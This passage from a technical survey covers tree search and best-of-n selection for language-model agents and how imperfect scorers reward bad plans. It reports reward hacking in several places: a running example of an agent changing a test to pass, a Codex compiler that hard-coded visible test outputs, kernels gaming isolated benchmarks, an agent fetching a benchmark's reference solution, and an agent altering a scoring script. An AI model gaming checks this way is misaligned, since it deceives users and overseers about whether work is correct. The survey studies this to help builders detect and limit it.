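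| Problems from the MATH dataset | 1 finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 points | −3.1 points |
| Hardest level | +7.0 points | −23.9 points |

Beam search had an advantage in this comparison because it sampled eight candidates for every step it kept. It still did worse than repeated sampling at 32 solutions, and the gap was largest on the hard problems that search is supposed to help with. The researchers attributed 77% to 89% of the failed searches they examined to a step where the scorer rejected every partial solution that could have succeeded. An agent that must pick one answer would gain less from the extra variety of repeated sampling than these coverage figures suggest.

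Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the selected answer instead. Across 23 mathematics benchmarks, choosing the best of eight whole solutions reached 72.7% accuracy, and the best form of beam search reached 71.9% while generating considerably more tokens. A best-first search that stopped at its first finished solution reached only 46.0%. At least one of the eight whole solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so a perfect scorer would have added only about 7 points to the best-of-eight result. Both studies used small models from before 2026, and a better scorer could change the result.

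Tree search has done better in tasks where each step brings back new information. In *TreeFlex* (2026), an agent answers research questions by searching for documents and moving around its own search tree. With the same limit on context, its pass@8 was 66.0%, compared with 56.0% for a ReAct agent. On hard questions, it averaged 13.4%, compared with 3.9% for the ReAct agent. Part of this gain may come from searching more, since the tree agent made about 30 searches on the hardest questions and the ReAct agent fewer than four. But one attempt by the tree agent was more accurate than repeated ReAct attempts that made a similar total number of retrieval calls. The repeated attempts mostly found the same evidence again.

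Even when the environment provides feedback, the details of the search matter. Dihan and colleagues added parts to a GPT-4o web agent one at a time and tested it on 155 tasks. The agent solved 54.8% when it chose among several actions per turn without a tree. Adding a basic tree search lowered this to 51.6%, and adding rules for postponing risky actions and more careful backtracking raised it to 60.0%. The agent solved five fewer tasks after the first change and 13 more after the second, so the initial drop could easily be chance. A tree may not help by itself, so builders should compare the agent with and without one at the same total cost.

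## Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search returns to the same branches many times. It follows a branch to the end, records the outcome, and uses the average of these outcomes to decide where to look next. Breadth-first search, by contrast, scores each partial plan once and never returns to one that scored badly. Monte Carlo tree search dates from 2006 and became the core of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go, chess and shogi.

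### The four phases

In a language-model agent, each node of the tree is a record of the task, the actions so far and their results. The search repeats four phases until it succeeds or runs out of budget. In LATS, the version by Zhou and colleagues, they work as follows:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the scaffold moves to the child with the highest priority, level by level, until it reaches a node without children. The model generates nothing in this phase, but the environment has to return to that node's state.
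2. **Expansion.** The model samples n actions from the record at that node. The environment runs all of them, each result becomes a new child, and the model scores each child.
3. **Simulation.** The agent continues from the best child, sampling, running and scoring n actions at each level and following the highest score, until the attempt ends with a reward r, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure.
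4. **Backpropagation.** The scaffold adds one visit to every node on the path and averages the reward into each node's value:

V_new = (V_old × (N − 1) + r) / N

Here N is the node's number of visits, including the latest. This phase needs no call to the model.

New plans therefore appear only during expansion and simulation, and LATS tries out and scores each one. If an attempt takes seven steps and n is 5, a single iteration can run 35 actions. LATS stops as soon as an attempt succeeds, then executes that trajectory.

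### Choosing which branch to revisit

The priority in the selection phase usually comes from a rule called UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees:

UCT(s) = V(s) + w × √(ln N(parent) / N(s))

The first term favors children that have done well so far. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for children with few visits, and the weight w sets how much the bonus counts.

In the running example, suppose five draws at the root produced three different plans, and the search has since visited the root ten times.

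| Plan | Value | Visits | UCT with w = 1 | UCT with w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and fix the fault | 0.6 | 6 | 1.22 | 0.72 |
| Rewrite the module | 0.5 | 3 | 1.38 | 0.68 |
| Change the test | 0.3 | 1 | 1.82 | 0.60 |

With w = 1, the search next visits the weakest plan (changing the test), while with w = 0.2 it returns to the strongest. Even with w = 0.2, the search eventually returns to the weakest plan, because the logarithm keeps growing while that plan's visit count stays at 1. If the three values stay the same, this happens after 33 visits to the root.

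If the second visit to "change the test" receives a reward of 0, the plan's value falls to 0.15 and, with w = 1, the search moves on to rewriting the module. But if the reward is based only on whether the test passes, the visit receives a reward of 1, and LATS stops and returns the shortcut.

UCT ignores how likely the model was to propose a plan. A plan with a probability of 1% has only a 4.9% chance of appearing among five draws, but once in the tree, it gets the same exploration bonus as any other plan with as many visits. The search may then spend several iterations on a plan that, without search, the model would carry out once in a hundred decisions.

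Revisiting a node can't add a plan that the model didn't propose there. If all five draws at the root miss the honest fix, which happens about 3% of the time, another thousand visits only divide the search among the existing children. The fix might still turn up further down, for example after a rerun of the failed command, because the model draws new proposals at every new node. A builder estimating whether a search will find a rare plan should therefore count the draws at which the model could propose it, not the visits.

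### Weighting exploration by the model's probabilities

AlphaZero uses a different rule, often called PUCT, which multiplies the exploration bonus by a prior probability P:

priority(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to all actions) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value of action a in situation s, N is the number of visits to it, and c is a constant. In AlphaZero, a neural network supplies P. In a language-model agent, P can be the probability that the model assigns to the action. *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses the rule this way to search for chains of facts that explain how a drug treats a disease.

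The model's probabilities for the three plans, rescaled to sum to 1, are 0.714 for the fix, 0.271 for the rewrite and 0.014 for changing the test. With c = 1 and the same values and visits as before, the priorities are 0.92, 0.71 and 0.32, so the search returns to the fix. If the values don't change, the search doesn't try changing the test a second time until the root has had about 2,000 visits.

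Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed what this rule does to the distribution of visits. Let p be an action's prior probability, q its value, and y its share of the visits, counting one extra visit for each action. With k actions and N visits, the priority becomes

q + λ × p / y, where λ = c√N / (k + N)

Visiting the action with the highest priority raises its share y, which lowers its priority. The priorities of all the actions therefore move towards a common value α, and solving for y gives

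y = λp / (α − q)

These shares maximise the expected value minus λ times a KL divergence from the model's probabilities, so the search gives up some value to stay close to those probabilities. UCT has a similar interpretation, but with a different measure of divergence and a uniform prior. This prior pulls the search towards visiting every plan in the tree equally, however unlikely the model was to propose it.

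The pull weakens as the search grows, because λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N. The table applies the formula to the plan that changes the test, which has a prior of 1.4%. The first row keeps the plan's value at 0.3, and the second assumes a selector that values it at 0.9.

| Value of changing the test | Share after 100 visits | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
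| 0.9 | 70% | 90% | 97% |

The prior keeps the search from spending effort on unlikely plans with poor scores, but it gives little protection against unlikely plans with high scores. This is because of the direction of the KL divergence. The penalty, KL(p‖y), is large when the search abandons plans the model favors but small when it takes up a rare one.

In board games, the effect of search depends on the constant c. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used the AlphaZero-style rule with networks trained to imitate human players. In chess, the network trained on the strongest players predicted the human's move 53.2% of the time without search. With 50 iterations per move, this rose to 54.3% at c = 2 but fell to 52.4% at c = 0.5, which gave more weight to the value estimates. With some settings, search predicted human moves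 better than the network alone and beat it in more than 90% of games. Moderate search can therefore make a program much stronger while keeping most of its choices close to the original model's.

A rule that favors likely actions is harder to apply when the agent writes its own actions, because it has no list of moves with their probabilities. Suppose the model samples five actions and one of them is to change the test. Counting samples gives that action a probability of 20%, even if its true probability is 1%. For a more accurate estimate, the scaffold needs the model's token probabilities or many more samples. LATS uses UCT, which doesn't favor likely actions, but part of each node's score depends on how often the model sampled the same action, which partly restores that preference.

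### Predicted results and real ones

The two best-known early versions of the method differ in how they obtain an action's result. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) introduced RAP (Reasoning via Planning), in which the language model uses one prompt to propose actions and another to predict the situation each action would lead to. RAP searches entirely in text and executes no actions until the search ends. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, also searches through imagined actions (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), but it uses networks trained to make the predictions.

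RAP's rewards can combine the model's log probability for the action, the agreement among repeated predictions of its result, the model's own judgment of whether the step is correct, and task-specific rules. After the last iteration, RAP can return the path with the highest value or the most visits, but the path from the iteration with the highest reward often worked best.

The main test was Blocksworld, in which a planner puts up to five blocks into a given arrangement. The table shows the share of tasks solved, grouped by the fewest moves a solution needs. All rows except GPT-4's use LLaMA-33B, an open model from early 2023.

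| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| Ten written plans, at least one correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one written plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP, 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

RAP had two advantages over the written plans besides search. At each step the scaffold used rules to list every legal move, so the model didn't propose moves, and part of the reward counted how many of the goal's conditions the predicted arrangement met. The experiment shows that a weak model can plan well when a program supplies the options and checks progress, but it gives little evidence about tasks where the model has to think of the options itself.

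On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model proposed its own steps, and the gain was small. RAP with ten iterations answered 48.6% of the problems correctly, while a vote among ten ordinary solutions answered 46.8%. Combining the answers from all ten iterations raised RAP's result to 51.6%.

LATS executes each action in the actual environment and learns from failure within a task. When an attempt fails, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try instead, and the scaffold adds this to later prompts. The reflections change which actions the model is likely to propose, so LATS can reach plans that the model had almost no chance of proposing at the start.

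Zhou and colleagues tested LATS with GPT-3.5 on 100 HotpotQA questions. The LATS and RAP runs in the table allowed 50 attempts per question with five actions per node.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| ReAct, one attempt | 32% |
| ReAct, best of 250 attempts | 42% |
| RAP, adapted to use the search tool | 54% |
| LATS with depth-first search instead of UCT | 42% |
| LATS without the model's ratings | 37% |
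| LATS without reflections | 58% |
| LATS | 63% |

Repeated sampling with a similar number of actions did much worse than the full LATS method. The model's ratings and the search rule made a large difference, while reflections accounted for a gain of only five questions. When the model answered from memory without the search tool, LATS scored 62% and RAP 60%, so most of LATS's advantage appeared when the model had real search results to learn from.

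These figures depend on the environment reporting whether each proposed answer was correct, which an ordinary agent is not told. The programming test was closer to normal use because the model wrote four tests of its own for each problem, searched over whole programs with those tests as the reward, and submitted one program to the hidden tests. On the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-3.5 reached 83.8% with LATS and 68.1% with Reflexion, which retries with written reflections but has no tree. The tree added much less with the stronger GPT-4, which scored 92.7% with LATS and 91.0% with Reflexion, a difference of about three problems out of 164.

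On WebShop, LATS had an average score of 75.9, compared with 59.1 for the best of 30 ReAct attempts. This score gives credit for partly suitable products. LATS made fully correct purchases in 38% of the 50 tasks, compared with 32% for ReAct, a difference of only three tasks. Zhou and colleagues observed that reflections in WebShop were often too generic to be useful.

### DeepSeek's failure and AlphaProof's success

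*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's attempt to use tree search to train a model on the results of its own searches, as AlphaZero had. The model marked its reasoning steps with tags, and DeepSeek used a search guided by a value model to look for correct answers. It then trained both models on the resulting solutions and meant to repeat the cycle with better models each time.

The paper gives two reasons why this didn't scale. Text offers exponentially more continuations than a chess position, so the developers capped how far each node could extend, but the search then tended to get stuck on locally optimal solutions. The value model was also hard to train to judge individual steps. Because it guided every step of the search, its errors limited the quality of the solutions and prevented a sustained cycle of improvement.

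The paper reports a failure only in using search for training. It says that tree search can still improve answers when a good value model already exists and could complement R1's long reasoning, but it gives no figures for that combination. Simple voting among R1's answers already raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 79.8% to 86.7%, and 64 attempts included a correct answer 90.0% of the time.

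Later work has looked for better ways to divide text into steps. *DeepSearch* (2025), which builds tree search into reinforcement learning, compared steps of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens and got the best balance with 256. Longer steps left fewer branches and made the search less likely to find a correct solution.

Formal proof avoids most of the difficulties that DeepSeek reported. A proof in Lean consists of short commands called tactics. Lean checks each tactic and returns the exact statements that remain to be proved. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces tree search in this field from HyperTree Proof Search, which was inspired by Monte Carlo tree search, to DeepMind's AlphaProof.

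*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof. A 3-billion-parameter network proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain. Lean runs the tactics, and the scaffold can save any state and return to it. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, the search has to prove all of them. On important paths, AlphaProof also samples more tactics at nodes it has already expanded.

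AlphaProof succeeded with the cycle that failed for DeepSeek, probably because Lean supplied reliable outcomes for about 80 million training problems. After training, the network solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search iterations. Earlier versions couldn't reach that rate even with far more search. AlphaProof also solved three of the six problems from the 2024 Olympiad.

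The table shows what additional computation bought. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| Method and computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants of the problem, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants of the problem, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

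Multiplying the search by 360 added 10 to 12 percentage points. Further gains came from training the network on variants of the problem it was trying to solve, which changes what it proposes. AlphaProof could therefore still gain a good deal from better proposals after an extensive search. The training used at least 100 times as much computation as the longest search, so the figures don't show which method is more efficient.

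### Mixing models to widen the tree

The proposals can also be changed with less compute by taking them from several models. *SYMPHONY* (Zhu, Tang and Yue, 2026) does this within a search much like LATS. At each node, a rule similar to UCT chooses which model proposes the next action, favoring models that have scored well and models that the scaffold has rarely called. The models share written reflections on failed attempts, and the search gives less weight to scores that a model reports with low confidence.

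Mixing models made the branches more varied. On MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, the four proposals at a node were all different less than 20% of the time with one small model and more than 80% of the time with three. The low sampling temperature of 0.2 probably exaggerates the difference, since it makes a single model repeat itself. The paper reports that higher temperatures didn't improve results, but those tests used the three-model mixture, which was already varied.

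The effect on success rates was smaller and depended on which models took part.

| Models in SYMPHONY | HotpotQA | WebShop, fully correct | MBPP in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 76% | 60% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 72% | 96.5% |
| Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 59% | 56% | 92.7% |

These comparisons within one scaffold are more informative than SYMPHONY's large lead over LATS, because the LATS scores in the paper match those that Zhou and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5, a much weaker model. Even the second row doesn't separate the effect of variety from the strengths of two other large models. In the cleanest test, adding two small models to GPT-4 raised fully correct WebShop purchases only from 60% to 62%. Mixing models seems to help, but the rest of the scaffold matters at least as much. Removing the shared reflections cut the small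 models' HotpotQA score from 59% to 45%.

*Task-Aware LLM Council with Adaptive Decision Pathways for Decision Support* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second design, in which each model has a store of partial trajectories from past successes. The scaffold usually calls the model whose store best matches the current situation.

Sampling from several models also brings in each model's bad proposals. If three models take equal turns and one proposes changing the test 5% of the time, about 1.7% of all proposals will change the test even if the other two models never do. UCT then applies the same exploration bonus to that plan as to any other, so a builder has to measure how often each model proposes rare plans.

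### When the extra cost pays

The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) names computation and the quality of the reward as the two main bottlenecks. The reward matters more, because a search with a poor reward can use a lot of computation and still end with a worse plan than best-of-n. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* recommends Monte Carlo tree search for complex reasoning only when the reward model is at least 90% accurate. That threshold is a rule of thumb, but measured results are consistent with it. Monte Carlo tree search, too, failed to beat best-of-n in Cinquin and colleagues' mathematics tests.

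Averaging over repeated visits doesn't correct for a scorer that consistently overrates a certain kind of plan. Each visit adds another inflated score, so the search explores those plans more.

Monte Carlo tree search is also slow, because each selection depends on the results of earlier iterations and the search can't run them all at once. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists limited parallelism among the method's weaknesses. Fifty iterations of seven steps take up to 350 sequential rounds of model calls, while fifty independent attempts of the same length can run in parallel and finish in seven rounds.

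*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) modified an AlphaZero-style search so that accuracy on GSM8K kept improving with larger token budgets. The modified search picks candidates by adding random noise to the model's log probabilities, then divides the budget into rounds and drops the weaker half of the candidates after each round. This fixed schedule also limits how long the search can keep returning to a poor branch.

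Tree search is therefore easiest to justify where the environment gives reliable results at intermediate steps, the agent can easily return to earlier states, and a correct answer is worth a long wait. Formal proof meets all three conditions, and a coding agent with good tests and fast snapshots may come close. For an agent that browses live websites or sends messages, the need for trial runs can be enough to rule out LATS.

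## When the selector prefers a bad plan

All of these methods end by keeping the candidate that the selector scored highest. If the selector makes mistakes, that candidate is more likely than an ordinary one to have a score that is too high. With enough candidates, the agent can do worse than it would with no selector.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. That estimate is usually too high, so the winner tends to pay too much.

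Suppose a candidate's proxy score is its true quality plus a random error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of a high score's lead over the mean then comes from quality and half from error. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the highest-scoring of eight candidates scores 2.0 above the mean on average, but its quality is only 1.0 above. For 100 candidates, the figures are 3.5 and 1.8. Drawing more candidates therefore still improves the one selected, though its score overstates its quality by more.

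Scoring errors matter only if they change the ranking of plans. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every plan's true quality. The ranking stays the same, so best-of-n picks the same plan as a perfect selector would. Large overestimates of rare plans are especially dangerous because testers seldom see those plans.

Another of Wahi's examples has five possible outputs:

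| Output | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy is within 0.1 of the truth for 96% of the model's outputs and badly wrong only for d and e. The exact averages under best-of-n are:

| Draws | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
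|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Eight draws usually include the best output, c, and include d or e only 28% of the time. With a hundred draws, the chance of including d or e rises to 98%, and the selector prefers either one to c. The proxy score keeps rising as the number of draws grows, so a builder who watched only it would see steady improvement.

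The running example behaves the same way when the selector ranks changing the test as the best plan. The agent's chance of executing the honest fix rises from 50% with one draw to a peak of 92.8% with six, and has fallen below 50% at 69 draws.

### Four possible curves

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

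With Wahi's second proxy, average quality falls steadily as the number of draws increases, from 0.31 with one draw to 0.18 with two and below 0.01 with eight, because the proxy gives its highest score, 0.90, to the common but worthless output a. Performance can also fall and then rise. Suppose a model writes an ordinary correct patch 49% of the time, a wrong but impressive patch 50% of the time, and an unusually thorough correct patch 1% of the time. If the selector ranks the thorough patch first, the wrong one second and the ordinary one last, the success rate is 50% with one draw, 8% with eight and 63% with 100.

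Average quality under best-of-n can have more than one turning point as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it has at most one, which is true if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, but not in general. Suppose the top-scoring millionth of a model's plans fail, the rest of the top ten-thousandth succeed, the rest of the top hundredth fail, and all lower-scoring plans succeed. The success rate is then 99% with one draw, 9% with 1,000, 90% with 100,000 and almost zero with 10 million. So a builder who has found one peak can't assume there are no others.

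### What scorer error costs

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives a bound on best-of-n that includes the term √(n ε²), where ε² is the selector's mean squared error. The term grows with n because the mean can be small even when the error on a rare plan is large. If all the error falls on one plan, which is sampled with probability p, the selector misjudges that plan by ε/√p, since p × (ε/√p)² = ε². About 1/p draws are usually enough to include the plan, so n draws can include a plan that the selector misjudges by about ε√n.

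In the running example, suppose the selector scores every plan correctly except the worthless test change, which it gives full marks, an error of 1. Then p is 0.01 and ε is only 0.1, but at 100 draws ε√n is 1, the whole range of the scale. The paper proves that best-of-n does lose this much in some cases, up to logarithmic factors.

No selection method can fully overcome an inaccurate scorer. Let p(y) be the model's probability of plan y, and q(y) the probability under a better agent that the builder would like to match. The paper defines

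C = Σ q(y)² / p(y)

This is the average factor by which the better agent raises the probability of the plans it executes. The paper calls it coverage, but it differs from the coverage measured by pass@k. For any selection method, however much computation it uses, there are cases where its true quality falls short of the better agent's by at least

¼ √(C ε²)

If the only good plan has a probability of 1%, C is 100, and with ε = 0.1 the unavoidable shortfall can be 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reaching rarer good plans requires a more accurate scorer as well as more draws.

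Best-of-n can do worse than this limit even with the best n. When C is moderate, its shortfall in the worst cases is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the limit is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, these are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. This happens because n controls both the chance of finding a good plan and the chance of finding an overrated one.

### Selecting less greedily

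The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, controls the strength of selection with a separate setting, β. It aims to execute plan y with probability

q(y) = p(y) × max(0, (score(y) − λ) / β)

where λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent normally never executes a plan that scores below λ. Above λ, a plan's probability grows in proportion to its margin. The method uses rejection sampling:

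1. Draw N candidates, score them, and calculate λ from the scores.
2. Draw new candidates one at a time. Accept each with probability (score − λ) / (R − λ), where R is the highest possible score, and execute the first one accepted.
3. If N candidates in a row fail to be accepted, execute the next draw.

A plan is at most (R − λ)/β times as likely under the intended distribution as under the model, however large N is. Quantilizers impose a similar cap directly by picking at random from a top-scoring fraction of the model's plans.

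The formula for q gives the distribution that maximizes the expected proxy score minus β times the χ² divergence, ½ Σ p(y) (q(y)/p(y) − 1)². Because this divergence squares the relative change in probability, it penalizes a large boost to a rare plan much more than KL divergence does. Making a one-in-a-thousand plan a hundred times as likely contributes about 4.9 to the χ² divergence and 0.46 to the KL divergence.

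A simpler rule keeps best-of-n's candidates but chooses among them at random, favoring high scores. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), the agent picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(score_i / T), where T is a temperature. This is ordinary best-of-n when T is close to zero, but as T grows very large the choice becomes uniform, which reproduces the model's own distribution.

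To compare the rules on the running example, suppose the selector gives changing the test a score of 1, the honest fix 0.9, the rewrite 0.5 and the rerun 0. With a very large number of draws, the results are:

| Rule | Fixes the fault | Changes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0% | 100% |
| Soft best-of-n, T = 0.1 | 94.2% | 5.1% |
| Soft best-of-n, T = 0.02 | 25.2% | 74.8% |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.2 | 97.5% | 2.5% |
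| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.01 | 88.2% | 11.8% |

Both softer rules can prevent the collapse, but only with suitable settings. If β is 0.001 or less, the pessimistic rule always changes the test too. Neither rule detects that the top score is wrong. They work here because the honest fix is much more common than the test change and scores almost as well.

With the right β, the pessimistic rule's shortfall matches the unavoidable limit up to a constant factor. The rule's quality can still decline as N grows if it starts out better than guaranteed, but it won't fall below the guaranteed level. In the paper's tests on school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic rule's did not collapse. The ideal β depends on C and ε, which builders rarely know, so they have to tune β.

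#### Tuning the strength of selection

Khalaf and colleagues show how to find the best n from a sample of candidates that have both proxy scores and true scores. The true scores might come from a judge that is too expensive to use every time. Let u be a candidate's percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and r(u) the average true quality at that percentile. Best-of-n selects percentile u with density n uⁿ⁻¹, so its average quality is the integral of r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

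∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

In the running example with the bad selector, the solution is n = 6.06, which rounds to the peak at six draws. The method, HedgeTune, also solves similar equations for the temperature of soft best-of-n and for a variant that draws a random number of candidates.

The researchers tested it on small models, following the approach Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used in 2022 to study over-optimization. One reward model stands in for true quality, and the proxies learn from its preferences. In a separate artificial test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 replies to one prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top-scoring 5%. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n.

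Tuning the number of draws, n, can't correct for an exploit that is missing from the calibration sample. A sample of 100 plans has a 37% chance of missing a plan that the model produces 1% of the time, and tuning would then set n too high. The best n can also differ between prompts, so a single setting may be too high for some tasks and too low for others.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, address the second problem by adjusting the rule for each prompt. They look at how closely the scores crowd toward the maximum, using the model

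P(score is within u of the maximum) ≈ u^(1/κ)

Only 1% of candidates score within 0.1 of the maximum when κ = 0.5, compared with 32% when κ = 2. The method selects much as best-of-n does when κ is small, because top scores are rare and a cautious rule would reject the few excellent candidates. It becomes more pessimistic when κ is large, because high scores are easy to find and selecting for the very highest adds more risk than benefit.

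Hsu and colleagues report that their method outperforms fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. However, it estimates κ from proxy scores alone, so it can't distinguish a prompt with many good candidates from one where the scorer overrates many bad ones.

### Passing the visible tests

Builders of coding agents often use test results to select among candidates, but tests rarely cover everything the user wants. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel with about 110,000.

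Each task has two test suites. The agent can run the visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine those features but add no requirements beyond the written specification. For example, a database query might join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

An outer program repeatedly asked a coding agent to improve the code, following one of three search strategies:

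- Linear refinement continues from the latest version and returns the last one.
- Autoresearch also follows a single line of versions, but keeps the one with the best visible score.
- AIDE searches a tree of versions, usually expanding the one with the best visible score.

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

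No strategy was the safest for every agent. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points with all three strategies. Codex did best on the held-out tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Longer searches didn't reliably help either, since the typical gap never disappeared and the worst gaps often grew.

In one AIDE run, Codex had to write a C compiler. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Another version contained a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their outputs, which the agent had computed with an existing compiler. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE selected this version and discarded the earlier one.

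Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but it could equally be an honest attempt by an agent that wasn't good enough. Weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and held-out pass rates, which fits that reading.

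A compiler written by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision also had a gap (14.5 points), although nobody had optimized it for SpecBench. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs. Its developers had used a large, established test suite that covered only valid programs.

When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler.

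#### Longer searches on smaller programs

An earlier study by the same group, in an appendix to *SpecBench*, found a clearer effect of search length. Agents tried to speed up 43 kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. They saw each kernel's speed in isolation, and the researchers later measured whether it sped up the training of a full model. The success rate in isolation exceeded the success rate in training by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Some of the kernels that succeeded only in isolation may not be exploits, since a kernel can be faster without noticeably speeding up a program that spends most of its time on other work.

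The researchers also had agents review their own history for signs of exploitation whenever the visible score improved. This cut the share of kernel runs with visible gains but no real ones from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm-design problems.

Evolutionary systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) face the same risk. They keep the programs that score well on an automatic evaluator and modify them to create new ones, so a single exploit can pass to later generations and may benefit every program descended from the first to use it. The kernel study mentions disabling gradients and tailoring code to a narrow range of input shapes as edits that could produce a false gain.

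### Shortcuts when a model selects each action

Bhandari and colleagues tested agents in which a second language model chose among candidate actions at every turn, and found that these agents rarely took shortcuts. The researchers had another model audit all 2,300 passing attempts for changes to the tests or the recorded score, copied solutions, and answers fetched from the internet. The auditing model could search the task files, the reference solution and the agent's full record.

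| Candidates per turn | Passing attempts | Shortcuts found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 430 | 4 (0.9%) |
| 4 | 931 | 9 (1.0%) |
| 8 | 939 | 4 (0.4%) |

The audit found shortcuts in 17 attempts, 13 of them among the 1,870 attempts that used selection (0.7%). Thirteen of the 17 exploited the environment or the checker. In three of these, the agent made a program exit early to skip the code that crashed. With so few cases, the data are compatible with selection either cutting the rate of shortcuts to about a quarter or doubling it. The auditor was again closely related to one of the selectors, so it may have undercounted shortcuts.

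In one attempt at an ambiguous task, the selector picked an action at turn 21 that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository. Its stated reason was that the source code probably defined the expected answer. Over the following turns, it kept picking actions that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. Each choice brought the agent closer to passing, which shows how a selector that rewards progress can favor a shortcut through a series of steps that each look reasonable.

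### Selecting on a hidden grade

Selection can also reduce shortcuts. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one agent rewrote the code of another for eight days. Each rewritten agent worked on research tasks and saw only public scores. The system then graded the agent's solutions on private data and kept the rewrite only if this grade beat the previous best. It accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites.

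The researchers then tested the agents on kernel problems that had played no part in the selection. They again measured how often a kernel ran faster in isolation but full training didn't. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% for an intermediate version and 32% for the final one. It was also 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

There were only 38 test cases, so the fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of about nine cases, and the lead over the engineers' agent is about three. The study also doesn't establish which changes were responsible. One possible cause is a new standing instruction to prefer solutions that generalize, with a reminder that a hidden test would decide the model's score. A new rule for penalizing suspiciously high scores had no effect, because it never changed which solution the agent selected.

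During the run, the system found a fault in one task's private scoring script, which crashed on every test case if any single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the script instead of exploiting it. But the repair would also have helped the agent's grade, so it is weak evidence that the system avoids exploits. The repair also shows that an agent could affect an evaluation meant to be out of its reach.

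### Why the findings differ

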